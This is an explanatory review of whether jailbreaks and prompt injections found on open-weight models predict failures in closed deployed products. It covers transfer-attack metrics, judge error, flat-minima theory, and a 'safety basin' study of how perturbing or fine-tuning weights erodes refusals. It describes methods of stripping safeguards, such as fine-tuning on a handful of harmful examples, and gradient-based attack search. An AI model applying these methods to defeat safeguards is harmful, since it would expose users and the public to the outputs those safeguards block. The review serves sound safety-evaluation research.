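# Whether safety failures found on open-weight models predict failures in closed deployed models

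## Open proxies, closed products and what it means to predict a failure

A large language model computes its answers from billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and inspect the model. Recent examples of these open-weight models include Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Amazon's Ergo. Other models are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights secret and lets users reach the model only through a product or a programming interface. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are closed.

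Open and closed models both have safety failures, such as jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material an AI agent reads, such as an email, that diverts the agent from its user's task. Researchers find many of these failures on open-weight models and want to draw conclusions about closed ones. The open model is then the proxy (many papers say "surrogate" or "source"), and the closed model is the target.

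### Why the research happens on open models

Much of the appeal of open-weight models is practical. A downloaded model doesn't change, so a researcher can repeat an experiment on the same weights a year later. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) add in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that open weights give access to the probability of every possible next word and to the network's internal states. Running a large model on one's own machines is still expensive and takes some skill, but hosting companies now sell cheap access to open-weight models, and publicly funded services in the United States and Europe let researchers examine the internal states of widely used ones for free.

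Open weights also let attackers use gradients to search for attacks. Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how wrong a model's output is. The gradient gives how fast the loss would rise or fall with a small change to each adjustable number. Developers use the gradient over the weights to improve the model. An attacker can instead use the gradient over the input to look for a small change that makes the output worse. Computing this gradient exactly requires the weights.

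In image recognition, such a search produces adversarial examples, which are pictures altered so slightly that a person hardly notices, but a classifier labels them wrongly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported these pictures in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and found that some also fooled classifiers with a different design or different training data. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed that this happens because networks trained on the same task learn similar functions, so a change that misleads one has a good chance of misleading another.

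A linear model multiplies each of its *n* input numbers by a weight and adds up the products. If every input shifts by a tiny amount ε in the harmful direction, the sum moves by ε × *m* × *n*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. An image has so many pixels that the sum can move a lot even when the change to each pixel is invisible. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen in them. On this view, the direction of the change matters much more than its exact endpoint, which would explain why a second model with roughly similar weights is vulnerable too.

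Researchers want to draw conclusions about closed models because most users use them. Products such as ChatGPT and Gemini have hundreds of millions of users, and the most capable models on sale are also closed.

### Three meanings of "predict"

The claim that an open model predicts a closed model's failures can mean that the same input will defeat both. Transfer attacks rely on this kind of prediction. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) describes a transfer attack as one that an adversary optimizes on models they can access and then uses successfully on another. This meaning matters most to attackers, because they need an input that works.

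A weaker claim is that the same kind of failure occurs in both models. For example, two agents may both obey instructions planted in a calendar entry, even though the wording that works on one fails on the other. This weaker claim is enough for a developer deciding what to test for.

People also use "predict" to mean that an open model ranks close to its target when models are ordered from most to least vulnerable. If it does, a researcher could estimate how vulnerable the target is without attacking it much.

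If one input defeats both models, they share a kind of failure, but they can also share a kind of failure without any single input defeating both. Ranking models by how many attacks succeed is separate from both of these comparisons. Two models could each fall to 20 attacks out of 100 with no attack in common, so they would tie in the ranking even though no attack transferred.

A test built for one of these claims may provide no evidence about the others. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured how often prompt injections, which it calls agent hijacking, took over several models. For each combination of model, attacker task and route of attack, it picked whichever of 31 public attacks had worked best in a trial run, then scored the model on fresh cases. This is a sensible way to imitate a real attacker, and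 the scores can be used to rank models. But each model may have faced a different attack, so the test cannot show whether an input that beats GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also beats a closed model.

### Measuring prediction with 100 attacks

For the claim about shared inputs there are simple measures. Suppose, as an invented example, that a researcher tries the same 100 attacks on a proxy and a target:

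| | Target fails | Target resists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy fails | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Proxy resists | 4 | 56 | 60 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the failure, here 40% on the proxy and 20% on the target. The target's rate over the whole set is the base rate. The transfer rate is the target's rate on only the attacks that work on the proxy, here 16 of 40, or 40%. Dividing the transfer rate by the base rate gives the lift, 40% / 20% = 2, so an attack that works on the proxy is twice as likely to work on the target as one drawn at random from the set. Sensitivity is the share of the target's failures that also occur on the proxy, here 16 of 20, or 80%.

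Papers tend to report the transfer rate, and alone it can mislead. Suppose the target had failed on 90 of the 100 attacks, including 36 of the 40 that beat the proxy. The transfer rate would be an impressive 90%, but the lift would be 1, and the proxy's result would carry no information, since nearly everything works on that target. Or suppose the target fails on 20 as before, while the proxy fails on only 5, all of them among the 20. Now the transfer rate is 100% and the lift is 5, the highest possible with a base rate of 20%. Yet sensitivity is only 25%. A failure on this proxy is a reliable warning, and a clean result on it is worth little. (Sensitivity always equals the lift times the proxy's attack success rate, so a proxy that rarely fails cannot show most of the target's failures unless the lift is very high.)

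Many studies keep only the attacks that beat the proxy and send these to the target. In such a set the transfer rate equals the base rate, so the lift is 1 by construction and the comparison has to come from something else. Szegedy and colleagues used random noise. Altered images of handwritten digits that always fooled one small network also fooled a second network, trained on the same images, 26.2% of the time, while noise of about the same strength caused errors only 2.6% of the time. Images made for the second network fooled the first 6.25% of the time, against 2.2% for noise. Images made for the first network fooled another network, trained on a separate half of the data, 5.9% of the time, against 2.4% for noise. Transfer was partial, and the rate can depend a good deal on which model is the proxy. Goodfellow and colleagues also found a difference by direction after they hardened a network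 by training it on adversarial examples. Images made on the ordinary network fooled the hardened one 19.6% of the time, while images made on the hardened network fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time.

All of these measures depend on counting successes, which studies do in different ways. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published attack success rates often count a goal as achieved if any of many tries succeeds. They examined one comparison in which one method got 392 sampled responses per harmful request and its rival got one. A request that succeeds 1% of the time on a single try has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. In their own experiment, they gave the open model Llama 2 7B Chat plain harmful requests with no jailbreak, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its responses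 highly varied, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once.

The judge, the person or program that decides whether a response counts as harmful, adds another error. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each fail on half of all attempts and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured failure rates are still 60% and 46%, because the judge's mistakes are mostly false alarms on one system and mostly misses on the other. They also cite a real case in which two judges frequently marked a safe behavior peculiar to Claude 2.1, a closed model, as harmful, a mistake they rarely made on other models. These errors matter most for claims about ranking, since a difference of 14 points can be enough to reverse an order, and hardly matter for a claim that some kind of failure exists, because a person can read the one response it depends on.

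### What closed access allows one to conclude

The word "target" can mean a language model or the product built around it. Users of ChatGPT or Claude deal with a product. Michaelov and colleagues list what such a product may include: a hidden system prompt (standing instructions from the provider), filters, web search, memory of past chats, and sometimes several models instead of one. When an attack on the product fails, an outsider usually cannot tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the attack. Michaelov and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem.

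They describe two further obstacles. The first is that providers change their products, often without notice, and withdraw old versions. On a test of recognizing prime numbers, scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions, and neither of those GPT-3.5 versions is still available. The second is that closed products return little besides text. Some interfaces give probabilities for the words they produce, but the authors know of no closed model that exposes its internal states.

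From this they rank the conclusions that a closed model can support. A closed model is enough to show that a system can do a certain thing (an existence proof). Measuring how often it does so works "only in principle", because the provider would have to guarantee a fixed version, and to their knowledge none does. Comparing it with other models requires both a fixed version and a solution to the credit assignment problem. Closed models can't be used to study internal mechanisms.

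This scale is fairly encouraging for the weakest of the three meanings of prediction, because a single success on the closed product shows that the kind of failure exists there. Fifty failed attempts prove rather little, since they don't show what stopped them or whether the next attempt would have worked. A transfer rate is an evaluation, so it holds for the product on the dates of the test and may no longer hold after the next update. A ranking of open against closed systems is the least secure of the three.

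Michaelov and colleagues write with science in mind, and their standard is in one respect too strict for safety work. Someone who wants to know whether a product will harm its users can test the model and its filters together, without working out which of them caused a result. Michaelov and colleagues allow for this. They say that closed systems with stable versions could be evaluated as complete commercial products, without learning why they behave as they do, and they recommend studying deployed systems when the subject is harm to the public. But when an open model is used as a proxy, it matters again which part of the product caused a result, because the proxy usually comes without the rest of the product.

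### How close the proxies are to their targets

The best open-weight models are now close behind the best closed models in general capability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open model's score on an index that puts models from different years on one scale, then found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached that score. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models, but the public date is the relevant one for predicting failures in deployed products.

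Other measures give somewhat larger gaps. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis covering 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. The gap can be much larger in a single field. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its launch by Raschka's measure. But in the British and American governments' hacking assessment, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it scored 32.2%, while top US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

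These figures describe the best available proxy, and a study may use a far weaker one. For example, Chouldechova and colleagues ran their experiments, published in January 2026, on Llama 2 models from 2023 with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

Models with similar capabilities can differ widely in safety behavior. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released the previous December. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working exploits step by step, and it answered sensitive biology questions far more often than the American models did. It resisted prompt injection better than other open-weight models but less well than the closed American ones. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI found that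 GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky cyber and biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its cyber test.

Some of that difference may come from the products rather than the models. In these safety tests, CAISI ran the American systems with their public safeguards on and ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that monitoring, classifiers and user bans depend on control over access to the model, which a developer loses by publishing the weights.

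## Sharpness as a measure, and its record as a predictor of generalization

With open weights, researchers can measure a model's sharpness without attacking it, by shifting the weights slightly and seeing how much the loss rises. If the loss rises quickly, the model sits at a sharp point of the loss landscape, the surface formed by plotting loss against weights. If it hardly rises, the point is flat. Many researchers have held that flat models generalize better, meaning they do better on data not used in training, and some have used flatness to explain why attacks transfer between image classifiers. If flatness had this effect in general, measuring it in an open model would help forecast the model's behavior on untested inputs. The evidence is mostly against a general link between flatness and generalization, though the link does hold in some settings.

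### The flat-minima hypothesis

Training ends near a minimum, a point where no small change in the weights lowers the training loss. Large networks have many minima that fit the training data perfectly, and these can perform very differently on new data. In *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber presented an algorithm that searches for flat minima. Their 1997 journal article, *Flat Minima*, defines a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays roughly constant.

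Their argument rests on description length. A simple model that fits the data is more likely to perform well on new data than a complicated one, and one measure of a model's complexity is the number of bits needed to write it down. At a sharp minimum, every weight needs many digits, because 0.7314 may work where 0.73 does not. At a flat minimum, 0.7 may be good enough, so the description is shorter and the model is less likely to have fitted accidents of the training data.

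A more visual argument, described in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023), is based on the fact that new data never give exactly the same loss surface as the training data. If the surface moves a little, weights at the bottom of a wide valley still have a low loss, while weights at the bottom of a narrow one may now have a much higher loss. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) mentions a related argument about margins. Changing a classifier's weights moves the boundary between its classes. If quite large changes leave every training example on the correct side, the boundary must be far from the examples, which should make the classifier more reliable on similar ones.

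The hypothesis became popular after Keskar, Mudigere and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, linked it to a practical problem. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, changes the weights slightly, and repeats with the next batch. Large batches make better use of parallel hardware, but Keskar and colleagues found that they reduced performance on new data by up to 5% and led to markedly sharper minima. They suggested that the gradient from a small batch is noisy enough to move the weights out of narrow minima, so training settles in wide ones.

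Their observation was a correlation, and something other than sharpness may cause the gap. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) notes that the gap had seemed to remain even when training continued until the loss stopped improving. But larger batches also mean fewer weight updates. With 50,000 examples, one pass gives 500 updates at a batch size of 100 and only 10 at a batch size of 5,000. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) reports later experiments that traced the gap to this shortage of updates and closed it completely by adjusting the number of updates.

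### Two definitions of sharpness

One definition of sharpness uses the curvature of the loss at a minimum, which for a single weight is the second derivative. For many weights, the second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian, with a row and a column for each weight. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions, and the largest, λ_max, is the curvature in the direction where the loss rises fastest. A small step of length ρ in that direction raises the loss by about ½ × λ_max × ρ². Some researchers instead use the trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues, which reflects how much the loss rises in a random direction.

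The other definition asks how bad the loss can get within a fixed distance ρ of the current weights *w*:

sharpness = max L(*w* + ε) − L(*w*), over all changes ε of length at most ρ.

For a small ρ at a minimum, this also equals ½ × λ_max × ρ². For a larger ρ, the two definitions can give different values because the surface may not stay parabolic.

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM; Foret and colleagues, 2021) is a training method based on the second definition. It tries to minimize the worst loss within distance ρ of the current weights, max L(*w* + ε), instead of L(*w*). Finding the true worst point at every step would take too long, so SAM approximates it (Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren, *Flat Minima and Generalization*, 2026). At each step, SAM computes the gradient at the current weights, moves a distance ρ uphill along it, and computes a second gradient there. It then returns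 to the original weights and takes a downhill step using the second gradient. Computing two gradients per step roughly doubles the computation needed for training. SAM has often improved accuracy, especially on images, and many people took this as evidence for the flat-minima hypothesis.

### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that one can change a network's sharpness without changing anything the network does. A network with two weights is enough to see how. It multiplies its input by *w₁*, replaces the result by zero if it is negative (an operation called ReLU, common in neural networks), and multiplies by *w₂*. Suppose there is one training example, with input 1 and correct output 1. As long as *w₁* is positive, the loss is

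L = ½(*w₁w₂* − 1)².

The loss is zero for every pair of positive weights with *w₁w₂* = 1. At such a pair, the second derivative is *w₂²* with respect to the first weight and *w₁²* with respect to the second, and the mixed derivative is 1. The Hessian therefore has eigenvalues 0 and *w₁²* + *w₂²*. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the curve *w₁w₂* = 1, where the loss stays the same.

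| | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output for a positive input *x* | *x* | *x* |
| Output for a negative input | 0 | 0 |
| Top eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 |
| Loss after the worst step of length 0.1 | about 0.011 | about 0.5 |

The two networks give the same output for every input, so they generalize equally well, yet one is 50 times as sharp as the other by the top eigenvalue. The step does so much damage at (10, 0.1) because adding 0.1 to the second weight doubles both that weight and the output.

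Dinh and colleagues proved the same for larger ReLU networks. Multiplying all the weights of one layer by a positive number α and dividing those of the next layer by α leaves the network's function unchanged, but the choice of α can make the top eigenvalue as large as one likes. The 1997 definition instead uses the size of the low-loss region, which can be infinite. In the example, the curve *w₁w₂* = 1 is infinitely long, and even a thin band around it has infinite area. Dinh and colleagues showed that every minimum in such networks belongs to a low-loss region of infinite volume, so all minima are equally flat by this definition.

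The objection proves that a sharp minimum can generalize well and that raw sharpness can't be the reason a network generalizes. Sharpness might still predict generalization among networks produced by ordinary training, which doesn't multiply layers by arbitrary numbers. To test this, researchers needed a measure that rescaling cannot change.

### Measures that rescaling leaves unchanged

Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues proposed in 2021, lets each weight change in proportion to its own size. If each weight in the example can change by up to 10%, the product *w₁w₂* can rise to at most 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21, which gives a loss of about 0.022 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that adaptive sharpness is unchanged by any rescaling that preserves the network's function, and show that the rescalings possible in modern image networks and transformers (the design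 behind today's language models) are of this kind.

Relative flatness, a measure by Petzka and colleagues from the same year, multiplies curvatures by the weights they belong to. In the example, the curvature for *w₂* is *w₁²*, and multiplying it by *w₂²* gives (*w₁w₂*)² = 1 at both points. For a real network, the calculation uses only the last layer but still takes a lot of memory. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, could not run it for one of their three image datasets because it needed more memory than an 80-gigabyte processor has.

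Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, went further and removed the redundancy from the landscape. The paper treats weight settings as one point if rescaling or reordering turns one into another, and it measures curvature on the space of these points. In the example, each curve of constant product *c* is a single point and the loss is ½(*c* − 1)², so (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are the same point.

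Miyagawa then proves a bound on this measure for training with batch size *B* and step size η. If training has settled at a solution that fits the data exactly, and small displacements from it don't grow on average, the curvature measure is at most 2*B*/η. Miyagawa also proves that a low value limits how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the training inputs and, under further assumptions, limits the error on new data. The 2*B*/η bound loosens as the batch grows, which agrees with what Keskar and colleagues saw. The assumptions are demanding, because the loss must be the squared error and new inputs must lie close to training inputs. Miyagawa tested the 2*B*/η bound on a network with 10 hidden neurons and 25 training examples, and it held in all 11 stable training settings.

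The middle link is the most relevant to attacks. Sharpness measures how the loss responds to changes in the weights, but an attacker changes only the input. Whether flatness with respect to the weights implies stability under input changes depends on the network and on constants in the bound that may be large.

### Tests on modern networks

Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the most thorough test of the repaired measures. They tested a strong hypothesis, that sharpness and test error rise together across models, and a weak one, that the flattest models do well, although some sharp models may too. They compared only models with the same design and training data, since a different design means a different loss landscape. They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is based on how often the sharper model in a pair has the higher error. It is 1 if this holds for every pair,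 −1 if it holds for none, and near 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

Their first group was 56 vision transformers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, with various training settings. Test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, a wide enough spread to test a predictor. Sharpness did not predict which models had lower test error. Under one version of the measure, the flattest models even tended to have the highest errors.

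The second group consisted of 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text. Nearly all of them had been fine-tuned (trained further) on ImageNet. Sharpness was again no guide to which models did best on ordinary test photographs. On three collections of unusual images, including sketches, the flatter models did consistently worse. Another group consisted of 50 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. Their error rates on one set of unfamiliar sentence pairs ranged from 45% to 95%, but the correlation with sharpness never exceeded 0.04.

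The results on unusual inputs matter most for predicting safety failures, because a jailbreak or an injected instruction is usually unlike the developer's training examples. Flat models should have done better than sharp ones on these inputs if the shifting-valley picture were correct.

Earlier studies had found positive correlations between sharpness and test error, and Andriushchenko and colleagues tried to reproduce them. They trained 200 convolutional networks (an older design for images) and 200 transformers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, kept those with at most 1% training error, and tried 12 definitions of sharpness. Among convolutional networks trained with the same data augmentation (random alterations of the training pictures), sharper ones had clearly higher test errors. Across all the convolutional networks, the correlation was 0.30 with one version of the measure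 and −0.36 with another. Among the transformers, it went as low as −0.68.

One of their two explanations is that sharpness largely reflects the learning rate, the size of the steps taken in training. In their experiments, larger steps led to flatter solutions. Large steps often help a network generalize when it starts from random weights, but when training starts from CLIP, they damage features the model learned from a much larger dataset, so flatness is associated with worse results on unusual images.

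The other explanation is that the right measure depends on the data. One example is a very simple network that predicts a number from a weighted sum of its inputs, where each coefficient is a product of two weights. With suitable scaling, average-case sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest of them. A small sum is a good sign for generalization when only a few inputs matter, while a small maximum is a better sign when all inputs matter about equally. On a task with 200 inputs, 90% of them irrelevant, average-case sharpness reached a correlation of about 0.8 with test loss. Someone who understands the data can therefore choose a measure that works, but this is hard for photographs and harder still for a language model whose training data are secret.

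### What theory now allows

Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, tested whether the flattest models always generalize, even if some sharp ones do too. They used a small task in which each input is a list of 1s and −1s and the correct output is the product of the first two. They measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian, proved which two-layer ReLU networks reach the lowest value, and trained networks with SAM on 100 examples of 30 numbers each.

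| Network design | Do all the flattest solutions generalize? | Does SAM reach one that does? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias terms | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified batch normalization | Yes, given suitable training data | Yes |
| Bias terms | No | No |
| Simplified layer normalization | No | Yes |

A bias term is a constant that a neuron adds to its weighted inputs. Both kinds of normalization rescale the neurons' outputs and are common in practice. Wen and colleagues group the four designs into three scenarios because the first two behave alike.

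With bias terms, a network can memorize its training data by using one neuron for each example, which switches on for that example and almost nothing else. For any new input the network outputs zero, which is never correct. There are over a billion possible lists of 30 numbers, so memorizing 100 of them covers almost none of the possible inputs. Wen and colleagues proved that this network is as flat as any that fits the data. A network with only four active neurons is equally flat and solves the task perfectly. In the experiment, SAM reached a flatter solution than ordinary gradient descent with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), but it did much worse on new inputs.

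With layer normalization, a memorizing network and a correct one again share the lowest sharpness, according to the theory, but here SAM found the correct one. Low sharpness can't explain that success because both solutions have it. Some other property of SAM must have helped, and Wen and colleagues don't identify it.

Schliserman and colleagues showed that flat minima can generalize poorly even in the simpler setting of convex problems, where the loss surface is a single bowl. In these problems, ordinary gradient descent with a suitable step size generalizes as well as possible when the loss is smooth. They counted a minimum as flat only if the loss was zero everywhere within a fixed radius, and still constructed a problem where a flat minimum has a large error on new data while a sharp one generalizes optimally. An algorithm that descends the exact worst-case loss can converge to a bad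 flat minimum. SAM, which only approximates that loss, can also end in a sharp minimum that generalizes poorly.

Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, proved that the flattest solutions do generalize in some settings. The rescaling objection leaves room for this result because rescaling can make a network as sharp as one likes but can flatten it only so far. In the two-weight example, *w₁²* + *w₂²* never falls below 2 as long as *w₁w₂* = 1. They studied two-layer networks with ReLU or similar units on random, normally distributed inputs, where the correct output depends on only a few directions in the data. Some networks fit the training examples even though their weights point in the wrong directions. For ReLU units, these networks stay sharper than the flattest solutions by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of examples, however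 they are rescaled. If the data contain little noise and the network can represent the true relationship closely, all the flattest solutions generalize.

Vardhan and colleagues' main theorems cover networks without bias terms, where Wen and colleagues also had a positive result. Vardhan and colleagues argue that the counterexamples depend on artificial data and that their own theorems extend to networks with bias terms. The claimed extension is hard to reconcile with the memorizing network. That construction requires only that every training example be a corner of the smallest convex shape containing them all, and random examples satisfy this when there are as many dimensions as examples, as in Vardhan and colleagues' setting. The result for networks without bias terms doesn't depend on this dispute, but it applies only to the flattest solutions, so it doesn't justify preferring the flatter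 of two ordinary networks.

### Sharper networks that perform better

Mason-Williams and colleagues studied how standard methods for improving generalization affect sharpness. They trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with ten random seeds. For each seed, every training method used the same initial weights and order of examples.

| Training method | Accuracy on new images | Relative-flatness measure (higher is sharper) |
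|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.0% | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 75 |
| Data augmentation | 88.6% | 2,903 |
| Data augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 4,971 |

The baseline networks were the flattest and the least accurate. The networks trained with augmentation and SAM were more than 100 times as sharp, yet they did better on corrupted images (71.4% against 58.6%), and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. Weight decay alone, however, made networks sharper without making them more accurate.

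Part of the contrast may come from how closely the networks fit their training data. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, it can lower its loss further just by becoming more confident, and Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that adaptive sharpness then shrinks toward zero as well. Judging from the reported gaps between training and test accuracy, the baseline networks on TinyImageNet, a harder dataset, got nearly all of their training images right, while those trained with augmentation got only about 71%. The augmented networks were about 50 times as sharp by another measure that is unaffected by rescaling, but had almost the same test accuracy. On that dataset, SAM by itself made the networks slightly flatter and raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7%, which is consistent with the original hypothesis.

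Mason-Williams and colleagues prefer to interpret sharpness as a sign of how complex a function the network has learned. In one experiment, small networks learned to separate two rings of points. The networks became sharper as the rings moved closer together, although all of them classified new points perfectly. Training on random labels increased sharpness far more, and those networks generalized badly. High sharpness can therefore mean that a network has learned a difficult task well or that it has memorized incorrect labels.

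Fan and colleagues found a similar ambiguity when they varied the training data. They measured how far they could move a network's weights in 500 random directions before the training loss passed a threshold, and computed from this the size of the low-loss basin around it. The direction of the relationship depended on what made the networks different:

- Networks trained on more handwritten digits generalized better, but in the landscape of a small subset of the digits their basins were smaller.
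- Networks trained with additional mislabeled examples generalized worse, and their basins were smaller as well.
- When only the batch size varied, networks in larger basins were more accurate, as in the work of Keskar and colleagues.

Sharpness is hard to use for comparing models from different developers. An open proxy and a closed target differ in training data, size, design and learning rate all at once, and there is no known rule for predicting whether the sharper model will generalize better or worse.

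Sharpness has better support as a predictor of what happens when someone changes the weights, which is what it measures. Watts, Li and colleagues (*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, 2026) studied how much of its earlier abilities a language model loses in fine-tuning. If fine-tuning moves the weights by a distance *D*, the loss on the original data rises by about ½ × *D*² × the curvature in that direction. They pretrained small models of 20 to 150 million parameters with SAM and with a standard method. After they fine-tuned a 60-million-parameter model on computer code, the original loss had risen by 0.1 with SAM and by 0.5 without it, at equal performance on the code. For a model with about a billion parameters, a late phase of training with SAM reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics and by 40% when they stored the weights with 4 bits each.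 The SAM models were no better before these changes, and the small ones were sometimes slightly worse.

### The safety basin

The same approach works for refusals. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested four open-weight chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna. For each model, they drew a random direction, scaled it layer by layer to the size of the model's weights, and moved the weights along it in steps. At each step they gave the model 80 harmful requests and counted how many it failed to refuse.

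In all four models, small changes to the weights barely affected refusals, but beyond a certain distance the attack success rate rose almost in a single step. Peng and colleagues call the safe region around the original weights the safety basin, and they found that it was wider in larger models. Performance on knowledge and mathematics questions instead peaked at the original weights and declined gradually around them. The models still wrote fluent text after their safety failed, so incoherent output doesn't fully explain the change. However, the study identified refusals with a simple keyword search, which can misclassify responses. It counted some responses from a model without safety training as refusals because the model was repeating the safety language in its own instructions.

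The researchers measured the basin with a score called VISAGE, which is meant to indicate how well refusals will survive fine-tuning. It is the safety margin (100 minus the attack success rate in percent) averaged over changes of up to half the size of the weights, in three random directions. Llama 2 scored 85.3 and Vicuna 73.3. After fine-tuning on 10 harmful examples, Llama 2 complied with 85.2% of 520 harmful requests and Vicuna with 89.2%. After 100 examples, the figures were 95.4% and 96.7%. Llama 2 complied less often both times, as its higher score predicted, but the comparison covers only two models, the differences are small, and both models had lost nearly all their protection. When the researchers mixed in an equal number of safe examples, both models stayed inside the basin and kept refusing.

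The basin's depth depends on the system prompt as well as the weights. For an early version of Mistral, deleting the system prompt cut the score from 74.1 to 20.8. Closed products usually keep their system prompts hidden, so even a developer's published score would describe the product only if the developer had measured it under the product's own prompt.

The width of the basin measures how well a model's refusals of plain harmful requests survive changes to its weights. It should not be read as resistance to jailbreaks, since someone attacking a deployed model changes the input. Peng and colleagues tested some existing jailbreaks on the altered models and found that small random changes to the weights often made them stop working, even where the model's ordinary refusals were unaffected. For Llama 2 they had only six jailbreaks, of which four worked on the original model. Still, the result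 suggests that some jailbreaks are closely fitted to one exact set of weights and so would be unlikely to transfer to another model.

Nobody outside the developer can map the basin of a closed model. The method requires repeatedly adding a chosen amount of noise to every weight and running the altered model, while a product or programming interface only accepts inputs. Some developers do sell fine-tuning of closed models, which changes the weights indirectly. Peng and colleagues cite work in which 10 harmful examples were enough to undermine GPT-3.5 Turbo, and other work that removed GPT-4's protections with 340 examples and a 95% success rate. These experiments show that a path out of the basin exists, but not how far the weights moved or what lies in other directions, so they can't yield a VISAGE score. All four open models had a basin, so closed chat models plausibly have one too, but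 only the developer could measure its width.

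## Flatness and the transfer of attacks between image classifiers

Researchers have also used flatness to explain why an adversarial image made on one classifier often fools another. Image classifiers suit this question well because researchers usually have the weights of both the proxy and the target. They can make an attack on the proxy, count how often it fools the target, and measure how the two networks differ. Outsiders can't measure that difference when the target is a closed model.

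Flatness in this work can refer to the loss surface over the model's weights, as before, or to the loss surface over the image's pixel values, which the attacker changes. The attacker climbs the second surface toward a peak, where the classifier gives the correct label a very low probability. If the peak is flat, neighboring images fool the proxy almost as well, but if it is sharp, a slight further change undoes the attack. Flatness in the weights is a property of the whole model, while flatness around an adversarial image is specific to one attack on one image, so a single model can have both flat and sharp peaks.

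### The misalignment hypothesis

In *LGV*, Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022) proposed that the target's loss surface over images is roughly a shifted copy of the proxy's. An image at the top of the proxy's peak therefore falls slightly to the side of the target's peak. If the peak is broad, the image keeps most of its effect on the target. This is the shifting-valley argument for flat minima, with peaks in place of valleys and the target in place of the new data.

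The loss near a peak falls off roughly as a parabola, so if the curvature is λ and the shift is *d*, the attack's loss is ½ × λ × *d*² lower on the target than on the proxy. Suppose an attack raises the proxy's loss to 5.5. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the attack fails if the target's loss is below 0.69, because the correct label then has a probability above one half.

| | Shift of 0.5 | Shift of 3 |
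|---|---|---|
| Curvature 2 | Loses 0.25, attack works | Loses 9, attack fails |
| Curvature 40 | Loses 5, attack fails | Loses 180, attack fails |

A loss can't fall below zero, so the figures of 9 and 180 only mean that the image has left the peak. The broad peak tolerates a shift of up to about 2.2, and the sharp one a shift of up to about 0.5. Reducing the curvature by a factor of 20 therefore increases the tolerated shift by a factor of only about 4.5, the square root of 20.

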